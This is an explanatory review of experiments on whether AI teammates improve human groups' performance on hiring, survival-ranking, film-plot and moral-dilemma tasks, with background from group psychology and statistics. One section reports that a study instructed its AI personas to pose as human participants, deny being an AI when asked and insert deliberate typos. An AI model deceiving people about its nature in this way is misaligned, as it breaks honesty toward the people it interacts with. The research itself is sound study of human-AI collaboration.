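# Do AI teammates improve group performance? Evidence from analytical, creative and ethical tasks

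## What it means for an AI teammate to improve a group

An AI teammate is an AI agent that takes part in a group's work as a member would, by contributing to the discussion or to the product. Most of the agents in recent experiments run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They post messages in a group chat, summarise, object, draft text or edit a shared document. Researchers have tested them in groups that choose job candidates, invent film plots, write advertisements and argue about moral dilemmas, and have asked whether these groups do better than all-human groups.

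People who work with AI often do better than people who work without it, though the size and sometimes the direction of the difference depend on the task and on who is compared with whom. The experiments seldom show that people became better at collaborating, that is, at sharing what they know, dividing the work or handling disagreement.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the idea of a machine as a colleague to the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. In 1960, long before the technology existed, Licklider imagined people thinking with a computer as they would with a colleague whose skills supplement their own. Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart described computers as instruments that extend what a person can do. Researchers still disagree about whether to treat computers as colleagues or as tools. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues that designers should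 stop talking about teammates and build "supertools" that people control.

### Three ways to bring an AI into a group

Researchers use the word "teammate" loosely. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) reports that Hughes and Habli reviewed 53 experiments on human-AI teams and found very different set-ups under the same label. Nearly half of this literature concerns a single person who gives commands to an assistant that never acts first. For questions about groups, it helps to separate adding an AI to a group, replacing a member with an AI, and giving a group an AI as a tool.

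In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hiring decision in which each member held facts that the other two lacked. In two thirds of the groups, they added a language model that followed the chat and sent summaries, prompts to quiet members and objections to an early favourite. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of the unaided groups and in 56.5% of the groups with the AI. The AI did not replace a group member, so the difference is a fair measure of what its presence changed. The comparison does not show whether a human facilitator would have done as well or better.

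Improving a group is harder for an AI when it replaces a member, because it has to make up for the missing person before any gain can appear. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of three people with groups of two people and one AI, or one person and two AIs. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) compared pairs of people with pairs of one person and one AI. In both studies, a finding of "no difference" may mean that the AI did a human colleague's share of the work.

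The remaining people may also behave differently towards a machine. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team* (2025) reports an experiment in which teams with a supposed AI member did worse than human-only teams, especially on harder tasks, although a human expert was operating the "AI". Presumably some of that loss came from how people treated the member they took for a machine, since no real AI was involved.

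When a group uses AI as a tool, its members consult the AI as they see fit, but the AI is not a member of the group. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, despite its title, tested AI used this way. In the experiment, 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. This result is relevant to whether a person with AI still needs a partner for this sort of work, but it is weak evidence about what happens when an AI joins the partners' conversation.

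### Four things that can improve

The most obvious thing to measure is what the group produces together, such as a decision, a plan or an advertisement, but the result depends on the scoring rule. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously for some candidate, so some of the gain may reflect easier agreement rather than better judgement.

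Output per person can rise while output per team falls. Suppose two people working together write 8 advertisements in an hour, or 4 each. If an AI replaces one of them, and the remaining person and the AI write 6 together, output per person rises by half, from 4 to 6, but output per team falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. A firm that pays for human hours and can run as many AI agents as it likes will care about output per person, because two people with an AI each could write 12. But a client waiting for one team to deliver gets fewer advertisements.

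In Ju and Aral's experiment, pairs of one person and one AI submitted 50% more advertisements per worker than human pairs, but fewer per team (about 5.8, compared with 7.6). Neither figure isolates what the AI contributed. If a person working alone would also have submitted 5.8, the AI added nothing to the count, and the whole gain per worker came from not having to coordinate with another person. Ju and Aral did not test people working alone, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

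A teacher, or an employer who trains staff, might care most about how well each member later performs alone. To measure this, Yan and colleagues had every participant do a task alone, discuss it in a group for ten minutes by text chat, and then do the same task alone again. The gain is the second individual score minus the first. Because the second attempt comes a few minutes later and on the same problem, a person can score a gain by remembering a teammate's good answer and repeating it. The gain doesn't show whether that person would do better on a new problem a month afterwards.

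Finally, an AI teammate can affect the quality of the discussion, meaning whether members put ideas forward, respond to one another and build towards a conclusion. Yan and colleagues had trained raters score the chat transcripts on these points. They also asked members about psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up, disagree or make mistakes without being punished. These measures may not match performance. On a survival exercise, people who had worked with one other person and an AI instructed to be contrarian improved more individually than members of human-only groups. But the contrarian AI also lowered psychological safety and the raters' scores for discussion, which an evaluation based only on individual gains would have missed.

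In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish task-work, the actions by which members carry out their own parts of the job, from team-work, the knowledge, skills and attitudes that let members coordinate. An AI that writes good advertising copy improves task-work. The product gets better even if the people in the group communicate as they did before, or worse. Few experimenters do what is needed to show that team-work improved. They would have to measure coordination directly and, ideally, check whether the improvement lasts into a later task or survives the removal of the AI.

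### Augmentation and synergy

Even with the outcome settled, "better" needs a comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two. Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy means that people with AI do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. In terms of scores:

- augmentation = people with AI − people alone
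- synergy = people with AI − whichever is higher, people alone or AI alone

A positive number indicates augmentation or synergy. The threshold for synergy is at least as high as the threshold for augmentation, so a result can easily show augmentation without synergy.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on fake hotel reviews, which they set beside a bird-identification task from the same experiment:

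| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

In the review task, AI help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the AI alone was more accurate still. In the bird task, where the AI was as accurate as it was on the reviews, people and AI together outperformed either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, but two tasks cannot establish this hypothesis.

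In the original experiment, reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), about 25 people per condition judged 30 reviews each. The researchers simulated the AI and fixed its answers so that 22 of the 30 were right, but told participants that it was 90% accurate. Seeing the AI's answers alone did not significantly raise people's accuracy. The 14-point gain seems to come from a version in which participants also saw a note on ten of the reviews, stating how often the AI was right about reviews of that type. The figure was 40% for five of those reviews and 20% for the other five.

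Since a review is either genuine or fake, an AI that is right only 20% of the time is useful if people choose the opposite of its answer. A participant who accepted the AI's answer on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the ten with notes would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. But participants' accuracy on those ten did not improve, and the gain came from the ordinary reviews, where they relied on the AI more. The combination fell short of synergy even though participants were shown the information they needed to achieve it. Cabrera and colleagues think that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still did not know whether to override it.

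The example illustrates the logic of the comparison. It doesn't show how well today's models would spot fake reviews, because the experimenters chose the AI's accuracy.

Augmentation is sometimes the right standard. Where law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the decision, using the AI alone is not an option, and the useful question is whether it helps that person. Otherwise a claim that people and AI are "better together" needs an AI-alone baseline, a condition in which the AI does the task without people. Such baselines are scarce. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons of people with and without generative AI, and only 171 of them came with a measure of the AI alone. (On average, their pooled estimates show augmentation without synergy.)

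Comparing the group with the AI alone makes little sense for some study designs. Córdova and colleagues, for example, withheld the candidates' ratings from their AI. The AI could help a group decide, but it had no basis for its own decision until the members began to talk, so alone it could only have guessed.

### How researchers score each kind of task

An analytical task has a correct or expert answer that researchers can score responses against. Yan and colleagues used a classic exercise in which people have crash-landed somewhere remote and freezing and must rank salvaged items by importance for survival. The score is the distance between a person's ranking and an expert ranking, and improvement means a smaller distance. The hiring decision and the fake reviews are also analytical tasks. Once the answer key exists, scoring takes no judgement, so the results are easy to interpret if one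 accepts the key.

In a creative task, a group has to produce something new and useful, and a person or a machine has to judge the result. Yan and colleagues had two raters score film plots from one to five for originality, elaboration and coherence, without knowing which groups had included an AI. Ju and Aral had members of the public rate the text and images of advertisements, then ran a sample of the ads on the social network X and counted clicks. They also computed how similar the texts were, since an AI can make each piece better while making them all more alike.

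A study's finding can depend on how it measures performance. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compares all-AI teams with human teams. Teams of three GPT-4.1 agents had an overall creativity score of 0.280, compared with 0.155 for teams of three people. Doubling the size of the AI teams barely changed their overall score because their ideas became more novel but less useful. A researcher who scored only novelty would have reported that bigger AI teams are more creative.

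Ethical tasks have no agreed answer, so researchers score the reasoning and not the choice. Participants in Yan and colleagues' experiment discussed whether a self-driving car that must put someone at risk should endanger its passenger, endanger several pedestrians or choose between them at random. Raters gave points for recognising the problem, for argument and for taking other perspectives, so a person could protect either the passenger or the pedestrians and earn the same score. A higher score therefore means a fuller or better-argued answer, not a morally better decision. A participant who picks up a few good arguments from an AI could also score higher without having thought harder.

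### Reading the results

Researchers use a standardised effect to compare results measured in different units, such as a ranking error, a rating out of five and a count of advertisements. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If people with AI score 75 on a test, people without it score 70, and the standard deviation is 10, the standardised effect is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group would do better than about 69% of the other group. Hedges' g, the version that Vaccaro and colleagues use, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the effect.

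The size of an effect measured in standard deviations depends partly on how much members' scores vary. The same five-point gain would count as 1.0 in a group whose members were more alike, with a standard deviation of 5, even though nobody had learned more. Effects of the same size can also differ in importance, as Vaccaro and colleagues note about their own pooled figures. An effect of 0.5 on speed matters less to a hospital than an effect of 0.5 on accuracy.

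The other recurring statistical idea in this literature is correction for multiple tests. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the AI had no effect, is below 0.05. If an AI has no effect, a single test therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and twenty independent tests have about a 64% chance of at least one. An experiment with three tasks, six kinds of group and several outcomes produces many tests.

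The simplest way to correct for running several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. When Ju and Aral checked whether random assignment had made their two sets of participants alike, they found a slight difference in one of five personality traits, with a p-value of 0.022. Multiplying by five gives 0.11, well above the threshold, so the difference is no longer significant. Yan and colleagues used the somewhat less strict Holm correction, which applies the strictest standard to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest.

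The correction changed Yan and colleagues' conclusions a good deal. People who worked with one other person and a contrarian AI had appeared less satisfied with their team than people in human-only groups, but the p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.627 after correction. The drop in psychological safety among people who faced two contrarian AIs remained barely significant, with the p-value rising from 0.003 to 0.049. A result that loses significance after correction does not show that the AI had no effect. Some conditions had only 29 or 30 people per task, and samples that small could easily miss a real difference of moderate size.

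## What research on human groups predicts for each kind of task

Psychologists were studying why groups fall short of their members' abilities long before AI teammates existed. In an early rope-pulling study by the French engineer Max Ringelmann, which Ingham et al. (1974) revisit, members of groups of eight pulled at only 49% of their average individual ability. If each person could pull 100 kg alone, the group would pull about 392 kg instead of 800 kg.

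Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers often failed to distinguish what groups accomplish from what they are able to accomplish. His model, as Jorgensen (1973), in *Group Size*, states it, is a subtraction:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

Potential productivity depends on what the task requires and on the knowledge, skills and tools that members bring to it. Process loss is the part of that potential a group loses because members coordinate badly or try less hard, which was 408 kg for the rope-pullers.

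An AI member can change both the group's potential and its process loss. It raises the potential if it knows something useful that the others don't, though if it replaces a person, the group loses that person's knowledge. It reduces process loss if it draws out quiet members or keeps track of what people have said. But it can also increase process loss, because members have more messages to read and may leave the work to the AI. Suppose a group could find 12 faults in a design but finds only 8. If an AI raises the potential to 15 and the loss from 4 to 7, the group still finds 8, and an experimenter who counts only the faults found will conclude that the AI had no effect.

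To separate the two terms, researchers need to estimate the group's potential. For analytical tasks, they can give every member all the facts and see how often groups then succeed. For creative tasks, they can pool the ideas of people who worked alone, but they have no comparable benchmark for moral questions.

### When a correct answer wins

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished tasks by how well a member with the right answer can demonstrate it to the others. The members must accept a common system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Those who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer, and the member who is right needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it. When all these conditions hold, a group can reach the right answer with only one correct member, which psychologists call "truth wins". Otherwise, the group usually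 adopts the right answer only if more members support it.

How much an AI teammate helps depends on how many members must have the answer for the group to succeed. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of solving a problem, an AI has a 60% chance, and members succeed independently. If one correct member is enough, a group fails only when everyone fails, so three people succeed with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The table compares this with a rule that requires at least two correct members.

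| Correct members needed | Three people | Two people and an AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 80% | 60% |
| Two | 22% | 34% | 60% |

Replacing a person with the AI helps the group by a similar amount whether a correct answer needs one supporter or two. But the mixed group beats the AI alone only when one correct member is enough. When a second supporter is needed, the two people often outvote an AI that is right, and the group does far worse than the AI alone. The same AI can therefore produce synergy (the group beats the AI alone) on a task with a demonstrable answer, but only augmentation (the group beats people without AI) on a task without one.

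Groups sometimes do even better than "truth wins" implies, and Lumen Learning's social psychology textbook adds "process gain" to Steiner's formula to account for such results. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) reports an experiment in which participants worked out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers by proposing equations and learning the answers. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. Groups of three also beat pairs, but adding a fourth or fifth member brought no further improvement. An AI that acted like one more competent member should therefore help a pair on this sort of problem more than it helps a group of three.

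In workplaces, however, members find it hard to know whom to listen to, and may care more about pleasing the boss than about being right, according to Nate Meikle, who studies organisational teams and was interviewed for *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022). An AI adds another difficulty because "truth wins" depends on wrong answers failing when someone tries to demonstrate them, and a language model can write a fluent, well-organised argument for a wrong answer. Members who cannot check the steps are then deferring to the AI, whether or not it is right.

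### Facts that only one member knows

In a hidden profile, no member starts with the right answer because each has only part of the evidence. The best option becomes clear only when members pool the facts that each holds privately. Stasser and Titus (1985) illustrate this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* with three people choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows all four facts for B and the same one fact for A, and each person also knows two facts for A that nobody else has. Each therefore sees three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they pooled what they knew, they would see seven for A and four for B, and choose A.

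Stasser and Titus tested this with groups of four students choosing among three fictional candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the facts among the members, only 18% did, although each group as a whole had all the facts. In Steiner's terms, 83% is an estimate of the groups' potential, and the 65-point shortfall is process loss.

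Facts that everyone in a group knows come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 66% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so someone who leans towards B has little reason to mention facts in favour of A that only they know. After the discussions, members whose groups had started with divided facts remembered more good points about the winning candidate than before, but most of them had already known those points.

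How an AI could help with this depends partly on what it knows. An AI that has only the commonly known facts will probably add to the support for B. One that asks members what they have left out, like the facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested, can reduce process loss without knowing anything about the candidates. An AI that can read everybody's notes could list all the facts, which would turn the hidden profile into the easy version of the task. That would help the group, but a shared document might work just as well.

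### Disagreement

Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more information if their members disagreed at the start, so in some groups they gave members facts that split their support between the two inferior candidates. But only 12% of these groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups whose facts all pointed towards the same inferior candidate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

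Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose an airline pilot. They formed the groups based on each person's initial preference, so they could separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member whose initial choice was right.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
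|---|---|
| All preferred the same inferior candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups without disagreement, and mentioned 71% of the available facts rather than 54%. Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by keeping the discussion going long enough for members to mention the best candidate's merits.

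The evidence that dissenters help is weaker when they are wrong than when they are right. The difference between 7% and 26% only just reached significance (p = 0.044), while the difference between 26% and 62% was larger and statistically much clearer. However, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not randomly assign who favoured the best candidate, and people who saw through a misleading set of facts may also have been better at arguing.

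Nemeth and Wachtler (1983), in *Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence*, found that dissent can affect how people think even when it does not persuade them. Participants adopted a majority's exact position more often than a minority's, but exposure to a minority led them to new, mostly correct solutions that the minority had not proposed and that participants would not have found alone. The finding is uncertain because Martin and Hewstone, in *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, later tested the theory on problems that people could solve by analogy and found a result that contradicted it.

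This work may not apply directly to AI, because the dissenters in the pilot experiment believed what they were saying. An AI instructed to object is closer to a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the group. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that devil's advocates improved group decisions in earlier studies, but that the structure they impose on the discussion might explain this. If so, a contrarian AI could work even when everyone knows it is following instructions. Without such instructions, an AI might agree with the group's early favourite, which would remove the disagreement that kept the better groups talking. Lou and colleagues warn that AI agents may be compliant in conflicts and overly accommodating.

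### Errors that members share

Many analytical tasks don't allow a clean proof. In Yan and colleagues' survival exercise, for example, nobody can derive the experts' ranking during a short chat, so members will often compromise. Compromise works somewhat like averaging, which helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, similarly attribute the "wisdom of crowds" to combining independent judgements from a large and diverse group.

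Independence matters a great deal. Suppose that n people each make an estimate, that each person's error has variance s² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), and that the errors of any two people have correlation r. Adding up the n errors gives a total with variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n², because an average is the total divided by n, gives the variance of the average:

s²[1/n + r(n − 1)/n]

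The first term shrinks as the group grows. The second comes from the errors that members share, and averaging cannot remove it.

With three members and unrelated errors (r = 0), the variance of the average is s²/3, or 0.33s². With r = 0.6, it is s²(0.33 + 0.40), or 0.73s². The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by 42% in the first case but only 14% in the second. Adding a fourth member with the same correlation would reduce the variance from 0.73s² to 0.70s², and adding more could never reduce it below 0.60s².

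An AI that has learned from human writing may well share common human misconceptions. If its errors correlate at 0.6 with those of two people, replacing a third person with the AI leaves the variance at 0.73s². If its errors are unrelated to theirs, the variance falls to 0.47s², even though the AI is no more accurate than the person it replaced. The 0.6 is only an illustration, and the real correlation will differ between tasks.

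Adding a second copy of the same AI can make a group's estimate less accurate. If one person and one AI make unrelated errors, each with variance s², the average of their estimates has variance 0.50s². Adding an identical copy that repeats the AI's estimate raises the variance to 0.56s², because the AI's errors now have two thirds of the weight. Copies with different instructions will not match exactly, but under these assumptions the second copy helps only if the correlation between the two copies' errors is below 0.75.

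All of this assumes that members are equally accurate and their estimates get equal weight. If the AI is much more accurate than the people, they would do better to give its estimate more weight, or to adopt it outright if the gap is large enough. Shared errors matter outside the laboratory too. PsyPost's *Smaller groups exhibit more accurate decision making* reports Kao and Couzin's finding that highly correlated information can come to dominate decisions when groups get too large. An AI that every member consults before the discussion could have the same effect in a group of three.

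### Waiting to speak

In creative tasks, process loss has a different source. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this fairly, researchers compare a group with a "nominal group", which is the same number of people working alone. They pool the nominal group's ideas and count duplicates once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such comparisons. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with pairs, showed no difference.

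Diehl and Stroebe considered three explanations. Members might leave the work to others, fear the group's judgement, or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time (production blocking). Their fourth experiment isolated production blocking. Sixty students, in sets of four, had 15 minutes to suggest ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat together and some worked alone. Others sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when one of the other three was talking, and the researchers told some of these students to speak only when all the lights were off.

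Sets of four who sat together averaged 56 different ideas, and sets who worked alone averaged 106. Sets in separate rooms who had to wait for the lights averaged 38 if they could hear one another and 46 if they could not. Those allowed to ignore the lights averaged 103. Each condition had only three sets, so the figures are rough, but the gap between those who had to wait and those who didn't is very large.

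Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people produce fewer ideas when they brainstorm together because they can hold only a few ideas in mind, and they stop developing new ones while they wait to speak. Lack of speaking time can't explain the loss, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the groups that sat together.

An AI could relieve production blocking by taking suggestions from everyone at once and passing them on when people are ready. But many experiments with AI teammates use text chat, where members can already type at the same time, so the AI has less blocking to remove than it would in a meeting. The benefit of removing it may also be limited. According to a later review by Stroebe and Diehl, even the most successful remedies had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached by working alone. An experimenter who wants to know whether an AI improved a brainstorming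 group therefore needs to compare it with a nominal group as well as an ordinary one, and ideally with a nominal group whose members each had the AI.

Lou and colleagues argue that AI agents place a lighter social burden on people than human colleagues do, which might encourage shy members to contribute. Diehl and Stroebe's results give little reason to expect a large benefit. Fear of judgement reduced the number of ideas in some of their conditions, but it explained little of the difference between groups and people working alone.

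An AI can also contribute its own ideas, which raises the group's potential, but it may give similar ideas to every group. If ten teams each think of 50 ideas, with no overlap between teams, they have 500 in total. If an AI then gives every team the same 20 extra ideas, each team's list grows by 40%, but the combined list grows by only 4%, to 520. A company that wanted variety from its ten teams would gain very little, even though each team benefited. Repeated ideas limit the value of pooling much as correlated errors limit the value of averaging.

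The AI's suggestions might also influence what people think of next. In an experiment by Nemeth et al., participants heard either a majority or a minority describe blue stimuli as green, and then gave word associations to "blue" and "green". Those who had heard the minority gave more original associations than people who had heard neither, while those who had heard the majority gave more conventional ones after their first answer. Word associations differ a lot from product ideas, but if the result carries over, an unusual suggestion from one AI could broaden a group's thinking, and two AIs that agree might narrow it.

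### Questions without a demonstrable answer

Groups have no agreed way to prove a moral answer, even if some moral answers are correct, so a member cannot win the others over with a proof. A person who wants to minimise deaths and a person who thinks a car must never sacrifice its own passenger can both reason carefully and still have no shared test for deciding who is right. They can settle some of the facts, such as whether the car has time to brake, and an AI might change someone's mind by correcting a factual mistake, but experimenters usually fix the facts of a dilemma in advance.

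When no answer can be shown to be correct, groups tend to adopt the majority view. Stasser and Titus cite earlier research in which groups followed something like majority rule on questions of judgement or social preference, and their own groups did much the same when choosing a student president. When three of the four members initially favoured the same candidate, that candidate won in 24 of 25 groups. This choice is not a moral dilemma, so extending the pattern to ethics is an inference. If the pattern holds, an AI could affect the outcome by adding a vote. In a group of two people and one AI, the AI's vote would settle the outcome whenever the two people disagreed, and the group's verdict could change even if nobody reasoned any better.

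Any improvement should therefore appear in the reasoning. Members can recognise that they overlooked a consideration, or that two of their claims conflict, even when they disagree about the verdict. An AI that raises the interests of a pedestrian nobody has mentioned gives the group another reason to consider. An AI that disagrees might prompt members to look for more reasons themselves, if Nemeth and Wachtler's result applies here. An AI that praises each person's first opinion should have little effect on the reasoning.

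### The predictions

For analytical tasks, an AI teammate should help most when it has a correct answer, or facts that members lack, and can explain it in a way members can check. A dissenting AI should help less when it is wrong than when it is right, and a second copy of the same AI should add much less than the first. If groups gained as much from an AI's bare answers as from answers with checkable reasons, that would count against this account, because it would suggest members were deferring to the AI. A second copy that helped as much as the first would also count against it.

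In creative work, an AI should increase the number of ideas per group, with a larger gain in spoken meetings than in text chats. This prediction is wrong if groups whose members would otherwise have to take turns don't produce more ideas when an AI collects everyone's ideas at once. Ideas should also become more alike across groups that use the same model. That prediction is wrong if ideas vary as much between groups with the AI as between human-only groups.

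The prediction for ethical tasks is less certain because it relies on research about other kinds of judgement. Scores for reasoning should rise when the AI contributes new considerations or real disagreement, and verdicts should mostly follow the majority, counting the AI as a member. If members take up the new considerations but independent raters see no improvement in their reasoning, the prediction about reasoning is wrong. The prediction about verdicts is wrong if a single AI regularly persuades two people who both began on the other side.

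## One experiment that compared analytical, creative and ethical tasks

In theory, an AI teammate may help more with some kinds of task than with others. To test this, researchers need to use the same AI and procedure for each kind, since otherwise different results could come from differences between the experiments. Yan and colleagues did this with 905 adults, each of whom ranked survival gear, wrote a film plot or judged a self-driving-car dilemma.

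The most notable result was on the survival ranking, where people who had talked with one other person and a contrarian AI improved much more than people from human-only groups. The evidence on the other tasks, and on how members got along, is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, partly because several of the headline figures are for the film-plot task only.

### How the experiment worked

Yan and colleagues recruited participants in August and September 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 80% lived in Europe or Africa, and about 70% worked full-time. Each person did one task alone, both before and after a ten-minute group chat.

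In the survival task, participants imagined that they had crash-landed in January in the woods near the border between Minnesota and Manitoba, and ranked 12 items from the wreck. The error score adds up how many places each item is from its position in an expert ranking. A perfect ranking has an error of 0, a completely reversed one has 72, and a random one has about 48 on average. Learning a single fact could improve a score a good deal. For example, the experts put a cigarette lighter without fluid first, because it still makes sparks. Someone who thought the lighter was useless and put it 11th, but otherwise kept the experts' order, would have an error of 20: 10 for the lighter and 1 for each of the ten items that moved up a place.

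The film plot had to begin with the world's first artificial general intelligence doing something unexpected in 2045. The dilemma was a choice between the life of one passenger and the lives of ten pedestrians. Raters scored perspective-taking out of 5, giving a 3 to people who argued from a single ethical framework and a 5 to people who weighed several perspectives against one another.

The researchers randomly assigned people to six types of group. One type had three people. Two types had two people and one AI, which was either supportive or contrarian. The other three had one person and two AIs, which were both supportive, both contrarian or one of each. The researchers did not tell participants that a teammate might be an AI, and every group member in the chat, human or AI, was named Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

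Of the 1,047 people who started, the researchers excluded 142, including 67 who had barely contributed to the chat. Excluding those 67 could bias the results if a dismissive AI made more people go quiet than a friendly one did, because the people it affected most would be missing from the comparison.

### Instructions for the AIs

Both personas had to pose as human participants and deny being an AI if anyone asked. They had to write messages of 1 to 20 words, keep at least half of their sentences short and unpolished, and make small spelling or grammar mistakes about 30% of the time.

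Yan and colleagues told the supportive AI to praise ideas, invite others to contribute, build consensus and disagree only gently. They told the contrarian AI to challenge or dismiss suggestions, interrupt consensus and assert its own view, and to be blunt, mildly dismissive and occasionally annoyed. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of disagreement from those of rudeness. A polite dissenter might have brought the same improvement without making anyone uncomfortable, or might have been easier to ignore.

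Chance largely determined when the AIs posted. Each AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds, give or take 6, and had a 50% chance of posting at each check, which works out to about 12 messages in ten minutes. No AI could post more than three messages in a row, and if two tried to post at once, one waited ten seconds.

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, analysed the survival chats that included one AI or none. The AIs posted a median of 10 or 11 messages, depending on the persona, and people posted a median of 10 to 12, so a single AI did not dominate by posting more often. But a person alone with two AIs probably read about two AI messages for each one they wrote.

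According to Yan and colleagues, the prompts contained no task-specific content, so the AIs had only the conversation and what the model had learned in training. However, Yan, Jin and colleagues mention a "task knowledge base" that both personas shared. They also identify the model as GPT-5, which may have seen this classic exercise in training, perhaps along with the experts' ranking. The AIs may therefore have been able to supply many survival facts even if their prompts contained none.

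### Who improved

The table shows the average gain from the first individual attempt to the second, in standard deviations.

| Group | People per task | Analytical | Creative | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 90–95 | −0.390 | −0.124 | −0.113 |
| Two people, one contrarian AI | 60–62 | 0.458 | −0.151 | −0.136 |
| Two people, one supportive AI | 57–61 | −0.005 | 0.212 | 0.016 |
| One person, two contrarian AIs | 29–30 | 0.044 | 0.129 | 0.040 |
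| One person, two supportive AIs | 29–30 | 0.234 | 0.095 | 0.386 |
| One person, one AI of each kind | 30 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.181 |

A zero in this table means an average gain rather than no gain. Suppose participants reduced their survival error by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The −0.390 for human-only groups would then mean an improvement of 2.1 points, and the 0.458 for groups with one contrarian AI would mean an improvement of 10.6. If the average improvement were only 2 points, with the same standard deviation, members of human-only groups would have got worse by 1.9. Readers therefore cannot tell from the standardised figures alone whether members of human-only groups improved or got worse.

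Each column's average, weighted by the number of people, is almost exactly zero, which suggests that the researchers standardised each task separately. If so, the table shows only how the group types compare within each task, not whether discussion helped people more with survival rankings than with film plots.

The direction of the survival scores is also slightly ambiguous. Yan and colleagues describe the measure as improvement in error, but they define every gain as the second score minus the first, which for an error score would be positive when people got worse. They interpret positive numbers as improvement, so they presumably reversed the sign. The raw errors would show whether they did.

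Under the paper's interpretation, members of groups with one contrarian AI gained 0.848 standard deviations more on the survival task than members of human-only groups (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.19). If gains follow a bell curve, the average person in these groups improved more than about 80% of people in human-only groups. That is a large effect for ten minutes of chat, and it remains clearly statistically significant after correction for the 15 comparisons between group types on this task.

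People with two supportive AIs gained 0.625 more than people in human-only groups. This difference was significant after correction (p = 0.029), but not when the researchers also controlled for how well each participant could tell AIs from humans (p = 0.061). The estimate barely changed, from 0.625 to 0.614, but it became less precise, partly because 34 of the 905 participants had no usable detection score. Because the result's significance depends on whether this control is included, the evidence is suggestive at best.

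All five group types with AI improved more on the survival task than human-only groups, by between 0.39 and 0.85. These five comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same 95 people from human-only groups. If those people happened to improve unusually little, all five kinds of AI group would look good. For instance, they might have started with better rankings and had less room to improve, and Yan and colleagues' analysis of gains doesn't adjust for first scores.

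### Whether the effect depends on the task

An effect that is significant in one task but not in another may still be the same size in both. To show that the task matters, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects. With one contrarian AI, the effect was 0.848 on the survival task and −0.028 on the film plots, a difference of 0.876 that remains significant after correction (p = 0.012). Yan and colleagues report this difference, rounded to 0.88, as the amount by which contrarian groups outperformed human-only groups, but that amount was 0.848 on the survival task. The two figures are close only because the contrarian AI made almost no difference to the film plots.

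The contrarian AI made almost no difference to moral reasoning either (−0.023), so there is fairly good evidence that the effect of a single contrarian AI depends on the task. But this is the only one of the ten interactions between task and group type that remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For two supportive AIs, the estimated effects are 0.62 on the survival task, 0.22 on the plots and 0.50 on the dilemma, and chance could easily explain these differences.

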